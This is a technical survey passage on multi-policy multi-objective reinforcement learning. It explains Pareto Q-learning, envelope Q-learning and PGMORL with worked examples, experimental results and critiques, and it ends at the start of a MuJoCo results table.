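# Multi-policy algorithms in multi-objective reinforcement learning: learning Pareto fronts and convex coverage sets

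## Pareto fronts, and how Pareto Q-learning learns a whole one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and ordinary methods look for the policy that collects the most reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective. Its formal model, the multi-objective Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a list of these rewards at every step. A policy's return vector is the total it collects on each objective, or the average total if outcomes are random. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor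 γ is between 0 and 1.

Often, neither of two return vectors is clearly better. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam operator who raises the risk of a flood by storing water for the irrigation season. One return vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates.

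The simplest way to pick a point on the front is to use a weighting, a list of non-negative weights that sum to one. Each return vector is scored by its weighted sum. The convex coverage set is the part of the front whose points are each best under at least one weighting. If the weighting is fixed in advance, ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted reward is enough, but often nobody can fix one. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a transport system that trades travel time against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily, and a committee whose members want different things. They argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. A multi-policy algorithm learns policies for many trade-offs, so people can choose among them after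 training.

Weighted sums cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy. Suppose three policies return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and let the weights on the two objectives be w and 1 − w. The policies then score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the outer policies always scores at least 5, so (4, 4) never has the highest score, although neither of the others dominates it. This happens because (4, 4) lies in a concave region of the front. If the middle policy returned (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest score for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. A user may well prefer a policy that weighted sums miss. In a mining example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner prefers a site with modest amounts of two minerals because it serves more clients, even though no pair of prices makes it the most valuable site.

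Choosing between policies at random can fill the gap. If a fair coin toss before each episode (one complete run of the task) decides between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the average return is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Users who accept such mixtures need only the convex coverage set to build the rest of the front. For problems with long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy on the edge between two neighbouring optimal policies has to randomise in at most one state. But no single episode in the coin-toss example returns (5, 5). Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, give a clinical example in which one treatment works well but has severe side effects and another is mild but weak. Choosing between them at random may look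 fine on average and still be unacceptable for each patient.

Researchers usually compare sets of policies by hypervolume, the area or volume between a fixed reference point and the set of return vectors. The two outer points above cover an area of 21 when measured from (−1, −1), and adding (4, 4) raises it to 37. The choice of reference point matters a good deal, because the outer points cover no area when measured from (0, 0). The usual small test problem is Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine loses one point per move and gains the value of the treasure it reaches. More valuable treasures lie farther away. The standard version has ten optimal trade-offs, from a treasure worth 1 after one move to one worth 124 after nineteen, and its front is concave.

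### From single values to sets of vectors

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé published in 2014, builds on two older methods. One is Q-learning, the standard single-objective algorithm, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step to a new state s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). When returns are vectors, this formula no longer works as written because they have no single maximum.

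The other ancestor is a dynamic programming method that D. J. White published in 1982. White stored a set of vectors for each state and action, and computed it from the sets of the states that could follow:

$$Q_{set}(s,a) = R(s,a) \oplus \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^{ND}(s')$$

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward vector, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and V^ND(s′) is the set of non-dominated vectors available in s′. The operator ⊕ adds a vector to every member of a set. Repeating the calculation carries good trade-offs back from the end of the task to its start. The calculation requires knowing R and T, a full model of the environment, in advance.

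White also showed that a policy with memory can beat any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Conquer*, illustrate this with a courier who is always in the same state and can either collect a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or deliver one, for (0, 3). A deterministic policy without memory must repeat the same action forever. Alternating the actions gives a return of (3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)), or about (15.8, 14.2) at γ = 0.9, a compromise that repeating either action can't achieve. However, the set of candidate policies in White's method grows exponentially with the length of the task, according to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024). Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) keeps the sets smaller by storing only vectors that are best under some weighting, so it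 misses the concave regions of the front. Like White's method, it assumes a known model.

Van Moffaert and Nowé wanted to learn White's sets without a model, but Q-learning's update is hard to apply to sets. The update averages an old estimate with a new one. If the old estimate is a set of five vectors and the next state now offers six, it is unclear which old vector to average with which new one. They considered labelling the vectors so that each could be matched from one update to the next, but the sets keep changing. Trying an action for the first time can add a vector to the next state's set that has no match. A labelled vector can also turn out to be dominated and be removed, losing what the algorithm had learned about it. Early in training, when the estimates are poor, vectors can drop in and out repeatedly.

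Their solution was to stop averaging the sets. For each state and action the algorithm stores the average immediate reward R̄(s, a) and, separately, the set ND(s, a) of non-dominated vectors available from the next state. After each step it updates the two on their own terms:

$$ND_t(s,a) \leftarrow ND\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q_{set}(s',a')\Big), \qquad \bar{R}(s,a) \leftarrow \bar{R}(s,a) + \frac{r-\bar{R}(s,a)}{n(s,a)}$$

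where n(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken a in s. Whenever the algorithm needs the full set, it puts the parts together:

$$Q_{set}(s,a) \leftarrow \bar{R}(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, ND_t(s,a)$$

The reward is a single vector, so it is easy to average. Pareto Q-learning replaces the future set with the latest one, so it doesn't have to match the vectors in the old set to those in the new one.

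That version is for deterministic environments, where an action always leads to the same next state. In stochastic environments, the algorithm keeps a separate reward and set of vectors for each next state it has seen, and counts how often each state occurs. It then combines vectors across the sets, weighted by those frequencies. This amounts to learning a small model of the environment after all. Combining the sets also multiplies the number of candidate vectors. Two possible next states with ten vectors each give a hundred combinations before pruning.

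### Exploring, and then following one vector

To choose actions during training, the agent must rank their sets of vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three scores. The hypervolume score ranks actions by how much area their sets cover. The cardinality score counts how many of an action's vectors remain non-dominated when the algorithm pools the vectors of all actions. With the Pareto score, the agent picks at random among the actions that have at least one such non-dominated vector.

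After training, a user picks a vector from the start state's set, and the agent has to deliver it. Choosing any non-dominated action at each state can fail, because the total may be dominated. For example, an agent might pass through two states in a row, each offering (10, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 10), with no discounting. Taking (4, 4) first is reasonable, because following it with (10, 0) gives (14, 4), which is on the overall front. In the second state, (4, 4) is again non-dominated among the three choices, but taking it twice gives (8, 8), which is worse in both objectives than the (10, 10) from taking (10, 0) and then (0, 10).

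So the agent has to remember what it is aiming for, and storing rewards separately makes this simple. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's example, action a in the start state gives an immediate reward of (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three actions, b, c and d, whose values are (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.6). The start state's set therefore contains (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). If a user asks for (2.2, 0.4), the agent takes action a, subtracts the reward (0.2, 0) from the target, and looks in the next state for the remainder, (2.0, 0.4), which is the value of action c. If the discount factor γ is below one, the agent also divides the remainder by γ before looking for a match. An exact match may not exist if the estimates have not settled or the environment is random, in which case the agent takes the action whose vector is closest to the target, measured by the sum of the absolute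 differences.

### The experiments

Van Moffaert and Nowé averaged every experiment over 50 runs. The agent explored at random with a probability that decreased with each episode. In separate test phases, they had the agent follow every non-dominated vector in the start state and computed the hypervolume of the returns it obtained. This is a stricter test than measuring the estimates in the table, since an estimated vector counts only if the agent can achieve it.

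Their Pyramid task is a grid in which 5 percent of moves go in a random direction and the rewards are slightly noisy. Its front is a straight line. All three scores brought the hypervolume close to that of the true front, and after about a hundred iterations the Pareto score did slightly better than the other two. Those two kept ranking equally optimal policies against each other, which drew the agent towards some parts of the grid and left estimates elsewhere out of date. A second task added water pressure as a third objective to a sea-treasure grid, with treasure values changed to make the front convex. The three scores performed almost identically on this task.

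Van Moffaert and Nowé used Deep Sea Treasure to compare Pareto Q-learning with older methods, all of which learn one policy per run. They gave a weighted-sum learner ten evenly spaced weightings. It reached a hypervolume of 768, but from iteration 200 it found only the two ends of the front, the treasures worth 1 and 124. The treasure worth 124 alone accounts for 744 of the 768, so a learner can reach a respectable hypervolume while missing eight of the ten trade-offs.

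Chebyshev scalarization did better, at 957. It scores a vector by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and can prefer points in concave regions. But Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge with it, because the convergence proof requires the scores of the steps to add up to the score of their total. For example, rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) each fall short of the ideal point (3, 3) by 3 on one objective, but their sum has no shortfall.

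Pareto Q-learning was slower than both at first, because their weights direct each run straight to one region of the front. It later overtook them with all three scores, and the variant with the Pareto score sampled all ten trade-offs. The result is convincing for a small deterministic grid with a known front. None of the three tasks combined randomness with a concave front, which is where the algorithm's claim to generality matters most.

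### Limits, and what later work found

Van Moffaert and Nowé argued that the algorithm converges because White's repeated pruning and the average rewards both converge, but they gave no formal proof. They designed it for episodic tasks with a finite number of optimal policies. In tasks that never end, the agent can return to a state and choose differently each time, and with a discount factor near one the sets can grow exponentially. The algorithm also needs a table with a row for every state, so they suggested fitting a curve or surface to each set instead. *Pareto Q-Learning* in MORL-Baselines, a current software library, is still tabular. Later algorithms that use neural networks do not keep explicit sets. Envelope Q-learning trains a single network to cover all weightings, and Pareto Conditioned Networks take the desired return as an input.

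Other researchers also used sets of vectors but maintained them differently. Wiering, Withagen and Drugan, in *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learned a model first and then ran dynamic programming on it. MPQ-learning, from Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz in *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also handles concave fronts. It solves the matching problem with indices that record which vector in the next state each estimate came from.

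In *Pruning Dominated Policies in Multiobjective Pareto Q-learning*, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz show how fast such sets can grow. They ran MPQ-learning on slices of Deep Sea Treasure, and the number of stored vectors peaked at 134 on average with only the first column of the grid and at 7,767 with six columns. Most of these vectors came from policies that go round in circles before heading for a treasure, and that look non-dominated until their estimates become accurate. A variant that stopped such policies from generating new ones cut training on the six columns from about 50,000 steps to 18,000, but it stored over 30,000 vectors. These counts are for MPQ-learning, and those for Pareto Q-learning may differ because it replaces its future sets at every visit.

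Another objection is that the vectors record only average returns. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose satisfaction with a treatment is its effectiveness multiplied by its comfort. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal odds, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A's average dominates B's, so Pareto Q-learning would discard B. But A always leaves this patient with a satisfaction of zero, while B gives 0.2025. The Pareto front suits someone who cares about averages over many runs, but it may leave out the option needed by someone who goes through the treatment only once.

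Their extension of Pareto Q-learning therefore stores whole distributions of returns and discards far fewer policies. But on random problems with 15 states, four actions and at most seven steps, a run took 17 hours on average and nearly 28 at worst, even with a cap of 20 distributions per set. Only about 3 percent of the policies it kept were on the Pareto front.

Randomness causes trouble even for someone who does care about averages. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tested Q-learning with vector values on a two-step task of flying a shipment to planet B and then returning to planet A. Faster routes fail more often. The user wants the fastest policy with at least an 88 percent chance of success. The best policy takes the direct route out and the safe one back, for a 90 percent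 chance and an average time of 14.5. The learner ended on this policy in 1 run out of 20. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero during training to remove noise, all 20 runs settled on the safe route out and the direct one back, which takes 19.9.

This happens because the learner decides locally. At B, the direct route home succeeds 90 percent of the time, which meets the threshold, so the learner takes it without counting the risk it ran on the way out. Noise is a second problem, because a small error in an estimate can move an action across the threshold. Ding and colleagues tested only single-policy learning, but say these issues can arise in multi-policy methods too.

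Pareto Q-learning seems able to avoid the first problem. It applies no threshold at B and keeps the safe route home, (1, −10), in B's set. Combining that route with the direct route out gives 0.9 × (1, −16) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.9, −14.5), which is the vector the user wants, and nothing in the start state's set dominates it. The noise is harder to avoid because dominance is as abrupt a test as a threshold, and a small error can remove a good vector until a later update restores it.

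Röpke, Reymond and colleagues judge that earlier methods for deterministic policies and concave fronts had succeeded only in purely deterministic environments. Their alternative, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, learns policies one at a time. It picks a point and uses a single-policy learner to search for a policy that beats that point on every objective. If the learner finds one, the algorithm adds it to the front; either way, it rules out part of the remaining space and picks another point. With a perfectly reliable learner, this provably comes within any chosen tolerance of the full front in a finite number of rounds, even in random environments. Such a learner is computationally demanding, since finding a deterministic policy with memory that beats a given point is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. With ordinary neural-network learners instead,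 two of the three versions Röpke and colleagues tested recovered the complete front of Deep Sea Treasure in all five runs.

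## Envelope Q-learning: one network for every weighting of the objectives

Pareto Q-learning needs a table row for every state, so it can't handle tasks where the state is, say, a frame of video. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) replace the table with a neural network. Their algorithm, envelope Q-learning, trains this network for all weightings at once. The network takes a state and a weighting as inputs and outputs an estimated return vector for each action, so with four actions and six objectives it outputs 24 numbers. The agent scores each vector with the weighting and takes the action with the highest score. To change the trade-off after training, the user only has to enter different weights.

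This works only if preferences are weighted sums. Under a fixed weighting, some vector always has the highest score, so the network needs one vector for each action and weighting rather than a set. The method therefore targets the convex coverage set and misses any compromise in a concave region of the front.

Earlier neural-network methods made the same assumption but handled one weighting at a time. Mossalam and colleagues (2016) used an outer loop, optimistic linear support, to choose the next weighting to train on. The loop picks weightings where the best known policies tie, because a new policy could improve the score most there. If the known policies return (10, 0) and (0, 10), they tie at equal weights with a score of 5. Training there might find a policy that returns (6, 6), which ties with one of the old policies when the first objective has a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The loop ends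 when training at the ties finds nothing better. Within the loop, Mossalam and colleagues used scalarized Q-learning, which stores vectors but picks the next action using only the current weighting. Abels and colleagues (2019) later applied scalarized updates to a single weight-conditioned network, which became the main baseline in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### The envelope update

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward vector r and arrives in state s′. It now has to improve its estimate for some weighting ω. Scalarized Q-learning considers only the vectors that the network outputs for ω in s′. The envelope update searches more widely:

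1. For state s′, compute the network's vectors for every action and for many other weightings ω′ as well as ω.
2. Score all of these vectors with ω and select the one with the highest score.
3. Multiply the whole selected vector by the discount factor γ, add r, and use the result as the training target for ω.

In symbols, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, \omega^*), \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\omega'} \; \omega^\top Q(s', a', \omega')$$

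For example, let the weighting be (0.8, 0.2), the reward (1, 0) and the discount factor 0.9. In the next state, the network's best vector for this weighting is (2, 2), which scores 2. The network has already learned the vector (9, 1) for another weighting, and this vector scores 7.4 under (0.8, 0.2). Scalarized Q-learning uses only the vector for the current weighting, so its target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (2, 2) = (2.8, 1.8). The envelope target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (9, 1) = (9.1, 0.9). If the current weighting were (0.1, 0.9), the envelope search would keep (2, 2), because (9, 1) would score only 1.8.

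A good policy found under one weighting is therefore available to all the others. With scalarized updates, the agent has to find it again for each weighting, helped only by the network's generalization between similar inputs. The method is called "envelope" Q-learning because the vectors this search selects for some ω lie on the outer, convex edge of the returns found so far.

The wider search also means that if (9, 1) is an overestimate, the error affects every weighting that favours it. Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, a standard remedy for overestimation in which one copy of the network selects the vector and an older copy supplies its value. The search also assumes a finite list of actions, so it does not directly apply to robot motors, which take continuous commands. For these, PGMORL trains a population of separate policies.

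### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues analyse an idealized version that updates every state, action and weighting exactly. They define the distance between two sets of estimates as the largest difference in score across all states, actions and weightings, with each vector scored under its own weighting. They prove that applying the update to both sets multiplies this distance by at most γ, so the update is a contraction. With repeated updates, the scores therefore converge to the optimal score for every weighting. The vectors themselves are not always uniquely determined, because different vectors can have the same score. At equal weights, for example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 5, so either is correct if 5 is the optimal score.

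The contraction claim is too strong as stated. Suppose one set of estimates is (5, 5) for every weighting, and another is identical except for (10, 0) at equal weights. Both score 5 at equal weights, so the distance between them is zero. But for the weighting (1, 0), the envelope search finds a best score of 5 in one set and 10 in the other, so a single update moves them apart. The algorithm still converges, because after one complete exact update, searching the vectors stored for the same action under other weightings can't improve the score. From then on, the updates for each weighting are ordinary single-objective updates, which converge.

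This also means that with exact updates, the envelope search gives no benefit after the first round. Its advantage must come in practice, when the network has learned some weightings better than others.

The theorem does not cover that case. In practice, the algorithm searches a finite sample of weightings and trains the network on small batches of experience. The paper's supplement proves convergence for small batches only under extra assumptions. It also shows that if the network always gets within ε of the exact update in a limited number of training steps, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, and nothing guarantees that training will keep ε small.

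### Training the network

The training loss has two parts: the squared distance between the target vector and the network's vector, and the absolute difference between their scores. In the example above, the target (9.1, 0.9) scores 7.46. A network output of (8.1, 4.9) has the same score, so the score part would be zero even though the vector is wrong, while the vector part would be 17. The vector part keeps the estimates close to returns that the agent can obtain, but Yang and colleagues say that it is hard to minimize directly because the front consists of many separate points and the loss is far from smooth. Training therefore starts with the vector part alone and gradually shifts to the score part.

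The algorithm also uses each step in the environment to learn about many weightings. It can do this because a stored transition contains a reward vector, which is the same whatever the weighting. At each training step, the algorithm samples a batch of stored transitions and a batch of new weightings, and computes a target for every pair, so ten transitions and eight weightings give 80 targets. The idea resembles hindsight experience replay, which relabels old experience with new goals.

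### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks, with five runs each. For the two tasks with a known convex coverage set, they measured the coverage ratio, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the agent's solutions that belong to the set, within a small tolerance, and recall is the share of the set that the agent found. If the set has 64 solutions and the agent finds 60, of which 54 are in the set, the coverage ratio is 0.87. For the other two tasks, they reported average utility, the mean weighted score over randomly drawn weightings.

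| Task | Objectives | Measure | Envelope | Scalarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex version | 2 | Coverage ratio | 0.994 ± 0.001 | 0.989 ± 0.024 |
| Fruit tree with 64 leaves | 6 | Coverage ratio | 0.987 ± 0.021 | 0.914 ± 0.044 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue | 2 | Average utility | 2.65 ± 0.22 | 2.38 ± 0.22 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 5 | Average utility | 321.2 ± 146.9 | 162.7 ± 77.7 |

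The Deep Sea Treasure result is weak evidence about the envelope update, since both methods found nearly all the solutions. It also isn't comparable with Pareto Q-learning's result, because Yang and colleagues changed the treasure values to make the front convex. The version with optimistic linear support did much worse there, at 0.751, and they could not run it on the tasks with five or six objectives because finding all the ties took too much computation.

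The fruit tree is a better test. The agent goes left or right at each fork until it reaches a leaf, which gives amounts of six nutrients. Yang and colleagues chose the rewards so that every leaf is best under some weighting, so weighted sums can find every leaf here too. They tested trees of three sizes. With 32 leaves both methods were close to optimal, but with 128 both covered less of the set. The envelope version did better at every size. Both methods improved when each training step used more weightings, and the envelope version needed fewer of them to reach the same accuracy.

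In Super Mario, the objectives are moving right, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and defeating enemies. The average doubled, but the runs varied widely. Yang and colleagues report a significant difference at the 0.05 level. With five runs per method, the reported means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.07 on a two-sided t-test, so the difference is significant at that level only on a one-sided test.

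The experiments also tested whether the agent could recover a hidden weighting. With its network fixed, the agent received only the total reward and searched for the weighting that earned the most. On the fruit tree, 15 episodes were enough to put at least 0.75 of the weight on the right nutrient in all six tests. Super Mario was harder, even with 100 episodes and a variant of the algorithm based on a different learning method. When the hidden goal was to collect coins, the search gave coins a weight of 0.70. But when the goal was to save time, it gave the most weight to staying alive, and when the goal was to defeat enemies, it favoured coins.

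### Can the weighted sum be replaced?

Replacing the weighted sum with another score to reach the concave regions, while keeping the vector-valued network, can go wrong because averaging several returns can produce a vector whose score differs from the score of any of them. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) call this problem value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

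In their example, the score is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. From state B the agent can obtain (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and both score 9. From state C the best option is (8, −3, −3), which scores 7. The agent should go to B. But the two options there tie, so it picks between them at random, and its estimate for going to B settles on their average, (7, −3, −3). That average scores only 5, so the agent goes to C instead, although nothing in the environment is random.

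Scoring by weighted sums limits the algorithm but avoids this problem. Vamplew and colleagues point out that if two vectors have the same weighted score, any average of them has that score too. An average also can't score higher than both vectors under any other weighting, so averaged vectors don't distort the envelope search either. With a non-linear score, the state would also have to include the rewards collected so far and the number of steps that have passed.

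Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, take another route to a non-linear score. Even when policies may randomize and the front has no concave regions, weighted sums tend to pick out the corners of the front, and a tiny change in the weights can make the solution jump from one corner to the next. To avoid this, Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of the shortfall score in Chebyshev scalarization. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that every weighting with only positive weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal return vector. If every weight also stays above some minimum, this vector changes gradually with the weights. A user can then reach the compromises between corners by adjusting the weights.

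Kubo and colleagues' proof does not extend to neural networks, but they tested a neural version on eight tasks with discrete actions. Among six methods, its average rank on hypervolume was 1.75, against 4.25 for a weighted-sum learner built on the same code. On expected utility, which averages the score of the best available policy over many preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping error margins. The benefit is therefore mostly that it covers more of the front. The comparison did not include envelope Q-learning.

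### Does the agent follow the weighting?

A network that takes a weighting as input may not use it. Hypervolume may not reveal this, because it measures which returns an agent reaches, not which weighting led to each one. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a weight-conditioned agent with two agents that never receive the weighting. All three used versions of PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy directly. In a multiplayer battle game, ordinary PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33 and the weight-conditioned agent only 0.37, even though ordinary PPO gives the user no control.

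De las Heras Molins and colleagues' own measure is the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher return, and 0 means no relation. In Tetris, the weight-conditioned agent's correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87 on all three objectives. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the objective about dying but −0.66 for one about corpses, so raising that weight tended to lower the return. They suspect a badly designed reward.

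The correlation must be interpreted carefully when there are three or more objectives. Under the weights (0.2, 0.8, 0), a perfect agent would choose the return (5, 10, 0) over (4, 0, 10). Under (0.3, 0, 0.7), it would choose (4, 0, 10), so its return on the first objective falls from 5 to 4 although the weight on that objective has risen. A correlation somewhat below 1 therefore doesn't prove that an agent has failed, but a strongly negative one is hard to explain any other way.

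The criticism applies only partly to the original tests of envelope Q-learning. The coverage ratio has the same flaw as hypervolume, but average utility avoids it because it scores each episode under the weighting the agent received. A newer benchmark uses both kinds of metric, and the algorithm performs poorly.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. They compared envelope Q-learning with three other weight-conditioned methods on 16 problems with two to five objectives. They tuned the three existing methods, including envelope Q-learning, separately for each problem. Envelope Q-learning had the highest hypervolume on one problem and the lowest on ten. Many of the problems have non-convex fronts or rare rewards, which puts a weighted-sum method at a disadvantage. But envelope Q-learning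 also came last on the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front. It reached 89 percent of the ideal hypervolume, while the others reached 97 to 100 percent.

The benchmark also includes an ordering score, a rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation between weights and returns. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.94 on the simplest problem and 0.49 on one of the harder ones, where the weights had essentially no consistent effect. Each result comes from five runs, which differed widely on the hardest problems, so Jiang and colleagues advise reading the comparisons as trends.

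An agent can cover the front better while following the weights less closely. On a problem with 100 demands and 100 resources, Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordinary network in their own PPO agent with one designed for graphs. Hypervolume rose from 3.6 million to 14.2 million, but the ordering score fell from 0.86 to 0.67.

They also raised the number of objectives to 20, and their agent still had an ordering score of 0.89. This is encouraging for weight-conditioned networks in general, but the test was easy because each objective depended on a single product and always increased with it. They did not run envelope Q-learning on this test, and the original experiments with that algorithm had at most six objectives.

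### Scaling it up, with language models setting the weights

In *From Intents to Actions*, Ericsson researchers Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) trace the algorithm's trouble with large problems to two design choices. A single agent has to explore every combination of state, action and weighting. The algorithm also sets how often each stored transition will be replayed when the transition is first recorded, and never updates that priority as the network improves. In their distributed version, many agents explore different regions of the space of weightings in parallel, while a central learner trains a shared network and keeps the priorities up to date.

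One system uses a weight-conditioned controller to run mobile networks, where an operator might ask for wide coverage with low energy use. One language model turns the request into a structured list of objectives and constraints, and another revises the list if the network can't meet it. An optimizer then searches for a suitable weighting and passes it to the controller. The translating model, which has seven billion parameters, got both objectives and constraints right for 11.3 percent of requests before fine-tuning and 98 percent afterwards. The operator never has to choose the weights, which helps because people find it hard to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. But this makes controllability more important, since the optimizer can only steer the network if changing the weights reliably changes what the controller does.

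## PGMORL: a population of policies for continuous control

Envelope Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, but a simulated humanoid robot may have 17 continuous motor torques to set at every step. Training one walking policy can also take millions of simulated steps, so starting from scratch for each of several hundred weightings would be wasteful. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGMORL, which instead trains a population of separate policy networks. The algorithm predicts how much each policy would gain from further training and concentrates training where the predicted benefit is largest.

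PGMORL trains on weighted sums of the objectives, as envelope Q-learning does, but it can change a policy's weighting between rounds. The same policy may train mainly for speed in one round and mainly for energy efficiency in the next. The algorithm stores every non-dominated policy it finds in an archive, which is its final output. The archive can therefore include a point in a concave region of the Pareto front if training passes through that region, but no weighting makes training settle there.

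### How the algorithm works

PGMORL begins with a warm-up. It creates several networks with random parameters and trains each under one of a set of evenly spread weightings, which gets them past the early stage where learning is noisy and hard to predict. It then repeats four steps, once per generation:

1. For each policy, predict how every objective would change after a fixed amount of training under various weightings.
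2. Choose the pairs of policy and weighting whose predicted results would improve the archive most.
3. Train the chosen policies in parallel, each under its chosen weighting.
4. Add the results to the population, and add any non-dominated ones to the archive.

The training step uses PPO, which relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state. PPO makes an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than the critic estimated. PGMORL's critic estimates a separate return for each objective, and the algorithm applies the weights afterwards. The critic therefore remains valid when its policy moves to a new weighting, a change that would invalidate a critic trained on a single weighted reward.

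For the predictions, Xu and colleagues assume that putting more weight on an objective improves it more, up to some limit. They fit a curve with four parameters to each policy and objective j:

$$\Delta_j(\omega_j) = A\,\frac{e^{a(\omega_j-b)}-1}{e^{a(\omega_j-b)}+1} + c$$

ω_j is the weight on objective j, and Δ_j is the predicted change in its return. The curve is S-shaped, rising from near c − A to near c + A, with its midpoint at b and its steepness set by a. The model has to be this simple because each round of training supplies only one data point, consisting of the weighting and the returns before and after. To predict a policy's progress, the algorithm fits the curve to past rounds that started from similar returns. Each curve depends on only one weight, so with three objectives it ignores how the remaining weight is divided between the other two.

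The selection step aims for a high hypervolume and a low sparsity. Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring points on the front are:

$$S(P) = \frac{1}{|P|-1}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\big(\tilde P_j(i)-\tilde P_j(i+1)\big)^2$$

where P̃_j lists the archive's returns on objective j in order. The formula squares the gaps between neighbours, adds them up over all objectives and divides by the number of gaps. PGMORL maximizes H + αS, where H is the hypervolume and α is a negative number that sets how much sparsity matters. Finding the best combination of training tasks is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm picks them one at a time. After each pick, it adds the predicted result to a provisional copy of the archive before choosing again.

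In an invented example of one selection step, the archive holds (2, 10), (5, 6) and (10, 1), the reference point is (0, 0), α is −0.1, and the algorithm can train two policies.

| Policy now | Weighting | Predicted result | Improvement at first pick | Improvement at second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | (0.8, 0.2) | (8, 5) | 13.9 | already chosen |
| (10, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (9, 3) | 9.9 | 2.7 |
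| (2, 10) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 10) | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The first pick is (8, 5), which raises the hypervolume from 43 to 55 and also fills the widest gap. The second pick is (3, 10), because (8, 5) now covers most of the area that would have made (9, 3) the next best choice. With α at −1, density would matter more and the second pick would be (9, 3).

### Policy families

When training ends, the archive is still a set of separate points. To fill the gaps between them, Xu and colleagues reduced each policy's parameters to two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard visualization method, and clustered the results. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, they found four clusters, or families. Each family covered its own continuous stretch of the front, and the robot's gait differed between families.

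Within a family, averaging the parameters of two neighbouring policies gives a usable policy between them. Xu and colleagues chose target returns along the front, built a policy for each by interpolation, and measured how far its returns were from the target. The error was below 1 percent on most problems. This is surprising, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a network that performs badly. Interpolation between families did not work in the same way, so a user who moves from one family to another has to switch abruptly between policies.

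This evidence does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a single continuous family of policies can't represent the front well. The policies descend from several networks with different random starting parameters, and such networks can differ widely in their parameters even if they behave alike. The families may therefore partly reflect the different starting parameters. A weight-conditioned network also doesn't have to produce intermediate behaviour by averaging parameters.

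### Results on the MuJoCo benchmarks

Xu and colleagues built seven test problems in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They compared PGMORL with five other methods, giving each the same number of simulation steps and running each six times. The table compares PGMORL with whichever other method had the highest hypervolume on each problem. On HalfCheetah, this was PFA, which gradually shifts the weighting during training. On every other problem, it was MOEA/D, an evolutionary method that shares good policies between weightings.

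| Problem | Objectives | Hypervolume: PGMORL | Hypervolume: best other | Sparsity: PGMORL | Sparsity: same other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
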